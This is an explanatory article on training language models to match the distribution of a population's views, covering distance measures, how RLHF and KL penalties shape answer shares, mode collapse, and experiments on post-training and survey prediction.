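# Training language models to match the distribution of human views

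## What does it mean for a language model to match a population's views?

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. When someone asks an assistant a question that has no agreed answer, they see one reply, but the model gave some probability to many others. Over thousands of conversations, those probabilities determine how often each answer appears, which can be compared with the share of people who hold each view. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an invented example in which people are asked whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In the example, 50% want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access. A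 model is distributionally aligned with those people if it gives the three answers about 50, 30 and 20% of the time. Researchers have been comparing models' answers with the distribution of human views since at least 2023, but attempts to train models to match that distribution are fewer and more recent.

### How a model comes by its answers

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. *Sampling* means drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, appending it and repeating until the response ends, so the same question can get different replies. *Temperature* is a number by which the software divides the model's raw scores before turning them into probabilities. Values above 1 make the probabilities more even, and values below 1 make them less even. At temperature 2, probabilities of 0.9 and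 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. At temperature 0, the most probable token is always chosen. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that raising the temperature spreads answers only toward an even split, and few populations split evenly.

A language model is first trained to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and all training after that is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated calendar entries. Tülu 3 405B, which is the same model after post-training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

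*Supervised fine-tuning* continues next-token prediction on selected examples, usually prompts paired with good responses. The loss is the negative log-probability of the example text, so if 30% of the examples for a prompt give a certain answer, training moves the model toward giving that answer 30% of the time.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) starts from people's choices between pairs of responses. A separate reward model learns from these choices to score any response; the language model, which at this stage goes by the name of the *policy*, then produces responses and shifts probability toward those that score well. A penalty keeps the policy near the *reference model*, the version from which this stage began. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

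$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the score and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how far the policy has moved. The KL weight $\lambda$ (Lambert writes it $\beta$) sets the price of moving. The score $r$ belongs to one response at a time and takes no account of how often the policy gives that response, which is part of the reason why preference training tends to concentrate a model's answers.

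*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the policy on the same pairs, without a separate reward model. The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference model, by more than that of the rejected response. The weight $\lambda$ has the same role as in RLHF.

### Three kinds of pluralism

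"Representing people's diverse views" can mean several things, and a model may do well in one sense and badly in another. The standard division of these meanings comes from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a roadmap for "pluralistic alignment".

*Overton pluralism* means covering all the reasonable views in one reply. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic reply to the question about car-free streets lays out all three positions, and a position with 20% support belongs in it as much as one with 50%.

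*Steerable pluralism* means that a model answers from whatever perspective a user or developer names, such as the view that access for people with limited mobility comes first. The model is judged on how faithfully its answer reflects that perspective, regardless of how many people hold it.

*Distributional pluralism* means matching shares, and it is the goal that training toward a distribution pursues. Sorensen and colleagues define it relative to a reference population $G$: the model is distributionally pluralistic if, for a given prompt $x$, it is as likely to give response $y$ as $G$ is. In symbols,

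$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) = P_{G}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every response } y.$$

The definition concerns probabilities, so no single reply can satisfy or violate it. It also has no definite meaning until someone specifies $G$. Because the distribution of human views is estimated from a sample of respondents, Wu and Bodhwani use an "approximately equal" sign and treat the target itself as uncertain.

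These goals can conflict. A model that sets out all three positions in every reply covers all the views, so it can't also give "expand broadly" as its answer half of the time. Sorensen and colleagues concede that one model may be unable to satisfy all their definitions.

They knew of no alignment procedure that explicitly made a model better match the distribution of a population's views. They suggested training on more text from the target population, in pretraining or later, because next-token prediction already encourages a model to learn the frequencies in its data. They also suggested training on population data such as survey answers, which evaluators also use to test for a match, but thought it was unclear how well the result would carry over to new questions and subjects.

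A 2023 method by Zhao and colleagues, which Sorensen and colleagues list under steering, comes close to being an exception to this statement. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as copying each survey answer into the training data in proportion to how many people gave it. The 2025 paper then took up the survey suggestion with a loss that directly compares the model's shares with the human ones. It is therefore fair to say that no recognised method existed in 2024, although there had been an attempt.

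### Where the target shares come from

Most work on the subject uses opinion polls to estimate what share of people hold each view, for practical reasons. Specialists have already written the questions, thousands of people have answered them, and the multiple-choice format makes their answers easy to compare with a model's.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built the dataset OpinionQA from 15 polls in the American Trends Panel, which the Pew Research Center runs in the United States. It holds 1,498 questions on matters such as guns, privacy, health and personal relationships. The target distribution for a question $q$ is a weighted count,

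$$D(q) = \sum_{h} w_h\, F(h,q),$$

where $F(h,q)$ marks the answer that respondent $h$ chose and the weights $w_h$, which sum to one, correct for kinds of people whom the sample over- or under-represents. Santurkar and colleagues computed this for all respondents together and again for each of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" measured models' views from their next-token probabilities instead of sampling answers. It presented each question with lettered options, took the probability that the next token would be A, B, C and so on, discarded all other tokens, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one. It compared refusals separately. On most topics, the nine models tested agreed with the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. The paper offered its dataset as a probe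 and warned developers against optimising for it indiscriminately, because an exact match with the US population might not be desirable.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces GlobalOpinionQA, which compares models' answers with those of countries, as OpinionQA does with American groups. It uses 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an international project that tracks beliefs over time. The target for each option is the share of a country's respondents who chose it, among those who answered the question. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The share who chose "a strong economy" was 41.2% in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia. The assistant tested in the paper, an Anthropic model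 trained with RLHF, gave that answer a probability of only 1.35%.

Their data also show that steering can succeed while matching fails. On another question, about 31% of Russians in the survey called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable and 42.1% called it acceptable. When instructed to answer as someone from Russia would, the model put 73.9% on "unacceptable" and 0.5% on "acceptable". The instruction shifted the model's answers toward a common idea about Russians, but well past the answers Russians gave in the survey.

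### Measuring the distance

Researchers need a single number for the gap between two sets of shares, both to measure how good a match is and to train toward a better one. Several such measures are in use, and they can give very different results. As an example, we can compare three models on the earlier invented question, where the human shares are 0.5 for broad expansion, 0.3 for expansion with exemptions and 0.2 for no change. Model A gives shares of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Model B is nearly the same but gives "no change" a probability of 0.001. Model C gives "no change" the right share but mixes up the shares of the other two.

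| | A: (0.9, 0.1, 0) | B: (0.899, 0.1, 0.001) | C: (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| KL, humans to model | infinite | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| KL, model to humans | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.124 | 0.122 | 0.114 |
| Wasserstein, in steps | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences, which for model A is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.40. This means 40% of the model's answers would have to change to match the human shares. The other two models also score 0.40. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) averages this distance over questions and groups and defines distributional alignment as that average. On its data, an even split over the options scores 0.363, while putting everything on the most popular human answer scores about 0.71,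 so a model that always picks the majority view does far worse than one that ignores the question. Total variation does not show which answers the model confuses, and it barely distinguishes a minority view that has become rare from one that has disappeared.

*Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* from humans to model is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(H \,\|\, M) = \sum_i H_i \log \frac{H_i}{M_i}.$$

Because the model's share is in the denominator, the sum becomes infinite if people give even one answer that the model never gives, as happens with model A. Model B moves one thousandth of its probability, and the divergence drops to 1.10 (using natural logarithms). Suh and colleagues chose this direction as their training loss because it penalises a model for underestimating answers that many people give. The same sensitivity makes it awkward for reporting results, since one near-zero share can outweigh many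 accurate ones.

KL in the reverse direction, from model to humans, is infinite only if the model gives an answer that no human in the data gave. Model A scores an unremarkable 0.42 on it, although its answers leave out the views of a fifth of the population. Kulkarni and colleagues derive training rewards from both directions, and they had to replace the zeros in one of their targets with small positive values to keep the reverse KL stable.

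*Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids the infinities by comparing both sets of shares with their average. For model A, the average is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The Kullback-Leibler divergence to this average is 0.092 from the human shares and 0.157 from the model's, and the mean of the two is 0.124. The measure is symmetric and cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, which makes it convenient for averaging over many questions. Durmus and colleagues measure similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is usually defined as the square root of the divergence. Because the measure is bounded, a missing minority answer no longer produces an unusually large value, and the divergences for A and B differ by only 0.002.

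None of these measures accounts for the order of the answers. In an example from Santurkar and colleagues, everyone in a survey answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers "not at all", but both models get the same total variation and KL scores. *Wasserstein distance* accounts for order by measuring the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, with neighbouring answers one step apart. For Model A, 0.2 of the probability must move one step (from "with exemptions" to "broadly") and 0.2 must move two steps, so the distance is 0.6. For Model C, 0.4 must move one step, so the distance is 0.4.

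This fix requires the options to lie on a scale. Santurkar and colleagues number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, which assumes equal spacing, and they have to handle options such as "neither" separately, placing them at the mean of the others. For a question about which party someone supports, the distance would depend on the arbitrary order of the options. The distance also doesn't specifically penalize the disappearance of an answer, so A and B both score 0.60.

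A bad model can score perfectly on any of these measures if the reference population is too coarse. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' views still produces 50% overall, so its total variation distance is zero from the whole population but 0.6 from each group. Using finer groups exposes such errors, but each group has fewer respondents, and at some point the target is mostly sampling noise.

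### A survey predictor and an assistant

Two kinds of system could use a matched distribution, and they ask for different things from training.

One kind of model is built to predict survey results. Its prompt contains a question and a description of a group, and it returns a probability for each answer option. Suh and colleagues suggest that a researcher could use such a model to pilot a questionnaire, find out which groups to over-sample, or test an analysis before paying for fieldwork. They present it as an aid to surveys of real people, not a replacement for them. The model need not hold a conversation, because the user only wants the percentages, and anyone can check these against polls that were not in its training data.

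Other researchers predict the same shares by having a model imitate respondents one at a time and counting its answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) does this with free-text interview answers, which a second model sorts into the survey's categories. This method does not guarantee that the shares match the population's. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models answered eight questions in the roles of 640 invented people. The resulting shares were 23 to 31 percentage points away from the surveyed population's, and GPT-6-sol, the main model in the study, was no closer than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. The models ran at temperature 0, so any variation in a model's answers to a question had to come from the descriptions of the people.

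The other kind of system is a general assistant whose own answers vary as people's do. Its users ask for advice or an opinion and seldom say which population's views they want the answer to reflect. Each user sees one reply, usually in prose with no lettered options, so the match exists only across many conversations. The developer has to choose the reference population. Sorensen and colleagues ask who that would be for a system like ChatGPT and leave the question open. They add that for many open-ended questions nobody has collected response frequencies, and that in some settings, such as customer support, variation between replies is a fault. The training must also preserve the assistant's other abilities.

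Suh and colleagues make this distinction, describing work on pluralistic alignment as aimed at "a similar yet different problem", because most of it trains on people's preferences between pairs of responses, whereas they train on the share of respondents who chose each answer. Success at predicting surveys is also limited evidence about an assistant's own answers, because a model can state a distribution that its answers do not follow. Meister and colleagues showed this by giving a model the probability that a biased coin lands heads and asking it to simulate a flip. When the model wrote out the probabilities, they were close to the correct values, but the probabilities it assigned to the tokens for heads and tails were badly off.

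## Why is training toward a distribution harder than measuring the match?

Suppose 60% of a town's residents want to close a street to cars and 40% want to keep it open. An evaluator can measure how well a model matches them by asking it the question several hundred times and comparing its split with theirs. Ordinary training, however, works on one answer at a time. If the model answers "close it" 90% of the time, it is 30 points off, but no single "close it" is a mistake, since most residents would agree with it, so a procedure that scores each answer separately has nothing to correct. It may even make the match worse. If "close it" scores slightly higher because more people prefer it, training raises its share from 90% toward 100%.

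### The optimum of expected reward

A short proof makes this exact. Suppose each answer $y$ to a prompt has a fixed score $r(y)$, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y).$$

This expression is linear in the policy, because it multiplies each probability by a constant score and adds up the results. Since the probabilities sum to one, it is a weighted average of the scores and cannot exceed the largest one. A policy that always gives one top-scoring answer reaches that maximum, so it is optimal. A policy that mixes several answers is optimal only if they all tie for the top score, and then always giving any one of them would do just as well, so a mixed distribution is never the only optimum.

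More accurate scores don't help if an answer's score stays the same however often the model gives it. Suppose the trainers score each answer by the share of residents who agree with it, 0.6 for closing the street and 0.4 for keeping it open. A model that matches the residents averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a model that always answers "close it" averages 0.60. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give an example with an even closer split in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, an accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher, and maximising that score alone produces a model that never gives the second. The minority view therefore disappears even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

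When answers tie, the objective no longer favours one of them, but it doesn't hold the model at any particular mix either. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how the probabilities move when a simple policy over a fixed list of outcomes climbs toward higher expected reward in very small steps. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes $i$ and $j$ changes at the rate

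$$p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $p$ is an outcome's current probability and $a$ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Take three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the two good answers have the same advantage of 0.2, but the first gets a push of 0.10 and the second only 0.06. The more common answer pulls ahead although it is no better. Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable even when rewards are equal, which goes too far. If every answer has the same score, all the advantages are zero and their equation predicts no movement.

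Chance can make a model's answers less evenly spread even when training rewards every answer equally. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, analysed a model that trains repeatedly on its own sampled answers, which amounts to giving every answer the same reward. On average its probabilities barely change, but its expected entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its answers, falls. For example, if a model starts at 50/50 between two answers and is equally likely to drift to 60/40 or 40/60, its average stays at 50/50, but either result is less even than the start. The proof assumes that entropy is concave along every possible update, so it establishes a tendency only under that condition.

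Supervised fine-tuning avoids the linearity problem because its loss contains the logarithm of the probability and is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as it appears in the examples. According to Huang and colleagues, supervised training moves the model toward a fixed distribution, while the target in reinforcement learning depends on the current model. But supervised training needs examples that contain each answer in the same proportion as the population. If a dataset has only one approved answer for each prompt, the loss is lowest when the model always gives that answer.

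### What the KL penalty changes

The RLHF objective is no longer linear in the policy, because its KL penalty contains a logarithm:

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \lambda \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

To find the best policy, consider the candidate

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \lambda \log Z$. If we substitute this for $r(y)$ in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and

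$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Each answer's probability under $\pi^*$ is its probability under the reference model multiplied by $\exp(r/\lambda)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. DPO has the same optimum.

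A mixed distribution can now be the unique optimum. Whether it is the right mixture depends on the scores, which in RLHF usually come from the *Bradley-Terry model*. This is an assumption about how scores relate to choices. It sets the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}},$$

so only the difference between the two scores matters. If 60% of residents prefer closing the street, then $e^{r_1 - r_2} = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ and the gap is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.405.

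With a uniform reference model, one that gives both answers half the time, the odds at the optimum are $\exp(0.405/\lambda)$, or $1.5^{1/\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 1$ the odds are 1.5 and the model answers 60/40, as the residents do. At $\lambda = 0.1$, with the same people, scores and reference model, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, about 58, and the split is about 98/2. Xiao and colleagues show that the match at $\lambda = 1$ holds for any number of responses, provided the reference model is uniform over them.

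Real reference models are not uniform. The table gives the share of "close it" answers at the optimum for three reference models when the human share is 60%.

| KL weight λ | Reference gives 50% | Reference gives 20% | Reference gives 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.1% | 23.4% | 91.7% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 27.3% | 93.1% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 95.3% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 93.5% | 99.8% |

If the reference model gives the majority answer 20% of the time, a penalty weight $\lambda$ of about 0.23 would produce the correct 60%. If it gives that answer 90% of the time, no weight can produce 60%, because increasing the penalty only brings the policy back towards 90% and reducing it pushes the policy higher. A developer who uses one $\lambda$ for all prompts can therefore expect the wrong mix on most of them, with the direction of the error depending on the reference model's leanings. Xiao and colleagues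 prove that the standard KL penalty does not generally reproduce people's preference shares. They replace it with a different penalty, *preference matching*, which belongs with the other methods that train on pairs.

### When the optimum collapses

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the formula for $\pi^*$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents it as a guarantee against *mode collapse*, in which a model's responses concentrate on one or a few answers although others are equally valid. The exponential is never zero, so every answer that the reference model can give does keep some probability, but that probability can be extremely small.

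GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask how small. They set aside the usual suspects, such as poor data or imperfect optimisation, and examine what the policy would look like if training solved its problem perfectly. Dividing $\pi^*(y_1)$ by $\pi^*(y_2)$ removes $Z$ and leaves

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\lambda}.$$

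If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their probabilities after training depends only on the gap in their scores divided by $\lambda$. With a gap of 0.1 and a $\lambda$ of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the higher-scoring answer becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. The model would practically never produce the lower-scoring answer, although its probability is above zero.

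If two answers have the same score, the last term vanishes and their ratio stays what it was in the reference model, whatever the value of $\lambda$. This is common in mathematics, where every correct solution gets a reward of 1, so a rare correct solution never becomes more likely relative to a frequent one. Similarly, if a developer tries to be fair by giving all reasonable views the same reward, the optimum keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for those views, even where they don't match the population's.

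When two answers differ in both score and reference probability, they become equally likely at a single value of $\lambda$. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which one answer scores 0.75 and another scores 1.0 but is about 6.7 times less likely under the reference model. These answers are equally likely when $\lambda$ is about 0.13. The more common answer is more likely above that value, and the higher-scoring one is more likely below it.

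The proof is narrower than the paper's title suggests, covering only two situations: a small $\lambda$ with unequal scores, and equal scores with very unequal reference probabilities. Outside them, the same formula gives well-spread optima, as the first column of the table shows. GX-Chen and colleagues also reversed the direction of the KL divergence in the penalty. This changes the formula for the optimum, but the same common settings still produce a single peak. Many researchers had expected the reversed penalty to preserve variety, because minimising that divergence on its own tends to make a simple model cover everything in its target.

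Their remedy changes the scores. It adds a bonus to good answers that the reference model rarely gives, sized so that all answers above a quality threshold become equally likely. That suits a search for varied solutions to a problem, but it would give our residents a 50/50 model. The same algebra can produce other mixtures. If $q$ is the target distribution and the reference model gives every answer in it some probability, then setting the scores to

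$$r(y) = \lambda \log \frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

makes $\pi^*$ equal to $q$. So the KL-penalised objective is able to represent a match. The difficulty is that scores learned from preferences in the ordinary way will not have this form except by coincidence, and constructing them directly requires knowing $q$ for each prompt.

### Training a model toward one side

These formulas describe where perfect training would end. *What is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tracks models during training, using a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions called CDEval. Each question has two reasonable answers, at opposite ends of one of six dimensions of cultural values. For example, a question about tolerance for uncertainty asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Other dimensions contrast individual choice with obligations to a group,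 or deference to a leader with having an equal voice. GPT-4 generated the questions, and research students reviewed them.

For each dimension, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model toward each end, for a total of twelve runs per configuration. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They also applied RLHF to Llama-3.1 and DPO to GPT-4.1 mini. Then they tested the models on questions left out of training, including every question about work or family.

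Their *default* measure is the fraction of questions on which a model favours the trained side when the prompt names no perspective. *Steerability* is how often it picks the right answer for each side when told to answer from that side. *Recognition* is how often it correctly identifies which answer expresses each side. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1. For the last column, the researchers trained the one-sided models further on recognition questions alone.

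| | Before | After one-sided supervised fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default favours the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The default starts at 50% because the average includes one run toward each end. We would expect a shift from the loss, but it is more surprising that the shift extended to questions about work and family, which the models had not seen in training. The default on those questions was 99%. Steerability also fell early, to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 updates.

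The loss of steerability looks smaller when models write freely. Dierking and colleagues removed the answer options and had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rate the replies from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. When told to argue for the side that training had opposed, Llama-3.1 scored 6.28 before the one-sided training and 5.12 after it. The final models almost never chose that side from a list of options, but their prose still leaned toward it on request. The default score for prose also moved, from 4.00 to 6.09, although the training data contained only multiple-choice questions.

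The RLHF runs test the role of $\lambda$, converted here from the inverse that the paper reports. At a weight of 0.2, the models favoured the trained side on 52% of questions, so their defaults had barely moved. The figure was 69% at 0.05 and between 86% and 96% at weights of 0.02 and below. The direction of this change agrees with the formula. In the DPO runs, the default collapsed almost completely at every weight, even at 2, probably because all the preference labels agreed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, any finite gap implies some disagreement among the labels, so unanimous labels favour an ever larger gap, which no fixed weight can offset.

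Dierking and colleagues also simulated disagreement, which is closer to the case of the divided town. They reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions before fitting the reward model. At a weight of 0.001, the policy trained on the 75/25 labels favoured the majority's side on 93% of questions, against 92% for unanimous labels, so reversing a quarter of the labels had no visible effect on the default. With 55/45 labels, the policy still favoured the majority's side on 70% of questions.

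Much of this is due to the reward models. Each question had only one label, so no question showed a 75/25 split, and the reward models learned to score the majority's side higher on almost every question. The gaps between the two sides' scores were also unreliable. For unanimous labels, the median gaps were between 0.08 and 0.50, which correspond to 52 to 62% agreement under the Bradley-Terry model. These gaps were far too small for the result at $\lambda = 1$, which depends on accurate gaps. For the 55/45 labels, the median gaps were 0.01 or less, but at $\lambda = 0.001$ a gap of 0.01 still multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring side by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

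The recovery after recognition training is encouraging for steerability, and it suggests that the one-sided models could mostly no longer tell which answer fitted the requested view. Few of the failures were refusals to follow the instruction. The recovery doesn't prove that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability, because the two tests have similarly worded prompts and practice on one may help with the other. For distributional alignment, the important number is the 90% in the top row, which shows that the models seldom favoured the opposing view unasked, even though they could express it again when asked.

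A smaller experiment with Pew survey data had similar results. It used 719 political questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans hold opposite majority views. Before the new training, the model favoured the liberal group's position on 82% of the held-out questions, and its steerability was only 46%. One-sided training lowered steerability to 31%, and recognition training raised it to 66%.

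All these results come from single runs, so they give no estimate of how much another run would differ. The default measure records only which answer is more probable, so a model at 55% and one at 99% score the same. In most RLHF setups, less than 40% of the probability was still on the two answer letters by the end, so those percentages compare only that small remaining share. The training signal was also one-sided by design, while developers combine many goals when they post-train a real assistant.

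### Which stage narrows the answers

The first evidence of narrowing came from comparisons of finished models. According to Xiao and colleagues, Santurkar and her co-authors observed in 2023 that models often assigned more than 99% of their probability to the dominant opinion. Durmus and colleagues tested an Anthropic assistant the same year, and it could be similarly lopsided. Those models are long out of date, and tests on a finished model cannot show which part of its training narrowed its answers.

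In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could measure each stage separately because the developers of Olmo 3 released a copy of the model after each one. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter models on 15 tasks, and used numerical representations of sentences to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. Three versions of Olmo 3 start from the same base model. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero skips the earlier stages and uses only reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

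| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Earlier studies traced the loss of diversity to DPO, the reward stage or supervised fine-tuning, depending on the task. In Olmo 3, the largest loss comes at supervised fine-tuning, and the data seem to matter more than the method. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. The comparison is less clean because Instruct's supervised stage started from a Think model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. But Instruct's stage recovered a median of 40% of the diversity Think had lost, which shows that supervised training can also widen a model's range of answers.

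The linearity argument should apply in full to Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, which has no KL penalty, but it describes only the optimum. Reinforcement learning had a small effect because training stops well short of that optimum, and because the rewards went mainly to answers that a program can check, which put little direct pressure on opinions. The effect was large where the reward did bear on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning lowered Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's, the largest loss at any single stage outside supervised fine-tuning.

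The Think version lost more diversity on questions of value than it did on average. Its diversity fell by 78% on PRISM, a collection of prompts that Karouzos and colleagues use to test for a single perspective on contested topics. Making the model skip its written reasoning did not restore the diversity, which suggests that the narrowing is in the trained weights, not the format of the answer.

Variety of text is only a rough guide to distributional alignment, however. The measure doesn't take into account what share of people hold each view, so a model could score high with a mix of views that no population holds. Text can also vary without any change of view. On a creative-writing task, the Think version's vocabulary became more varied while its stories became more similar in meaning. On PRISM, its answers became more alike but still contradicted one another, and Karouzos and colleagues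 could not tell whether it was expressing several positions or being inconsistent.

### Missing targets, noisy counts and quality

Even a training objective with the right optimum needs a target distribution, and most prompts have none. Dierking and colleagues found that preference datasets such as PRISM do not label responses by the perspective they express, so they cannot be used to calculate the share of each view.

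Sampled frequencies are also noisy. If a model matches the residents' 60/40 split exactly, the share of "close it" in a batch of 16 answers has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the model will seem to need correcting in many batches even though it doesn't. Dierking and colleagues therefore pool answers across prompts in *stance-distribution matching*, their proposed method for free text.

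Finally, a closer match can mean lower-quality text. On the creative-writing task, Think and Instruct lost 63% of the base model's diversity but won more than 97% of comparisons with it, while RL-Zero kept nearly all of the diversity and won only about half. Xiao and colleagues had a more basic version of this problem when they first trained OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model, to match preference shares over every possible string of text. Most such strings are gibberish, and the model began to produce them. Its perplexity, which is low for fluent text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF.

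## Can prompting or rescaling achieve the match without training?

A developer can change how often a model gives each answer without the expense of training, by rewording the prompt, asking the model for percentages instead of an opinion, or correcting its probabilities afterwards. These methods predict survey results about as well as people who guess how others will answer, and sometimes better. They help much less when the goal is for an assistant's own replies to vary as people's views do.

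### Three ways of reading a distribution

The same model's answers can look close to a population's or far from them, depending on how researchers measure the model's distribution. Meister and colleagues compared three methods. In the first, they took the token probabilities of the answer letters. In the second, the model wrote a sequence of 30 answers (ABBBAAB...), and they counted the letters. In the third, the model wrote out the percentages, which gives a *verbalised distribution*.

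Their benchmark has 100 contested questions from OpinionQA, 100 from GlobalOpinionQA and a new set of book ratings, in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a list of 235. The prompts named a group, such as Democrats, and asked the model to answer as that group would. Some prompts also included the group's real answer shares for the five most similar questions. The table shows the average total variation distance, where lower is better and an even split over the options scores 0.363.

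| | Written percentages | 30-answer sequence | Token probabilities | Knowledge-to-simulation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 35% |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not reported | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 9% |

All five models beat the even split when they wrote percentages, but their token probabilities did worse than the even split in every reported case. Meister and colleagues conclude that earlier work underestimated the models because it relied on token probabilities. That is right for predicting surveys, but token probabilities are still the relevant measure for an assistant because they determine what users see.

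The last column is the *knowledge-to-simulation gap*, the extra error when a model produces samples instead of stating the distribution:

$$\frac{\text{distance of the 30-answer sequence}}{\text{distance of the written percentages}} - 1.$$

Part of this gap is sampling noise. Even a perfect sampler would score 0.115, because 30 draws seldom reproduce a distribution exactly. A model might state shares with a distance of 0.226 and then sample from them perfectly. If the noise combines with the model's other errors roughly as independent errors do, its samples would score about 0.25, a gap of 12%. Noise alone could therefore explain GPT-3.5's 9% gap but not Opus's 44% gap.

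A sequence is also an easier test than separate conversations, because each letter the model writes can depend on the letters before it. In the biased-coin test, sequences of 30 flips came close to the probability in the prompt, but the token probabilities for a single flip did not.

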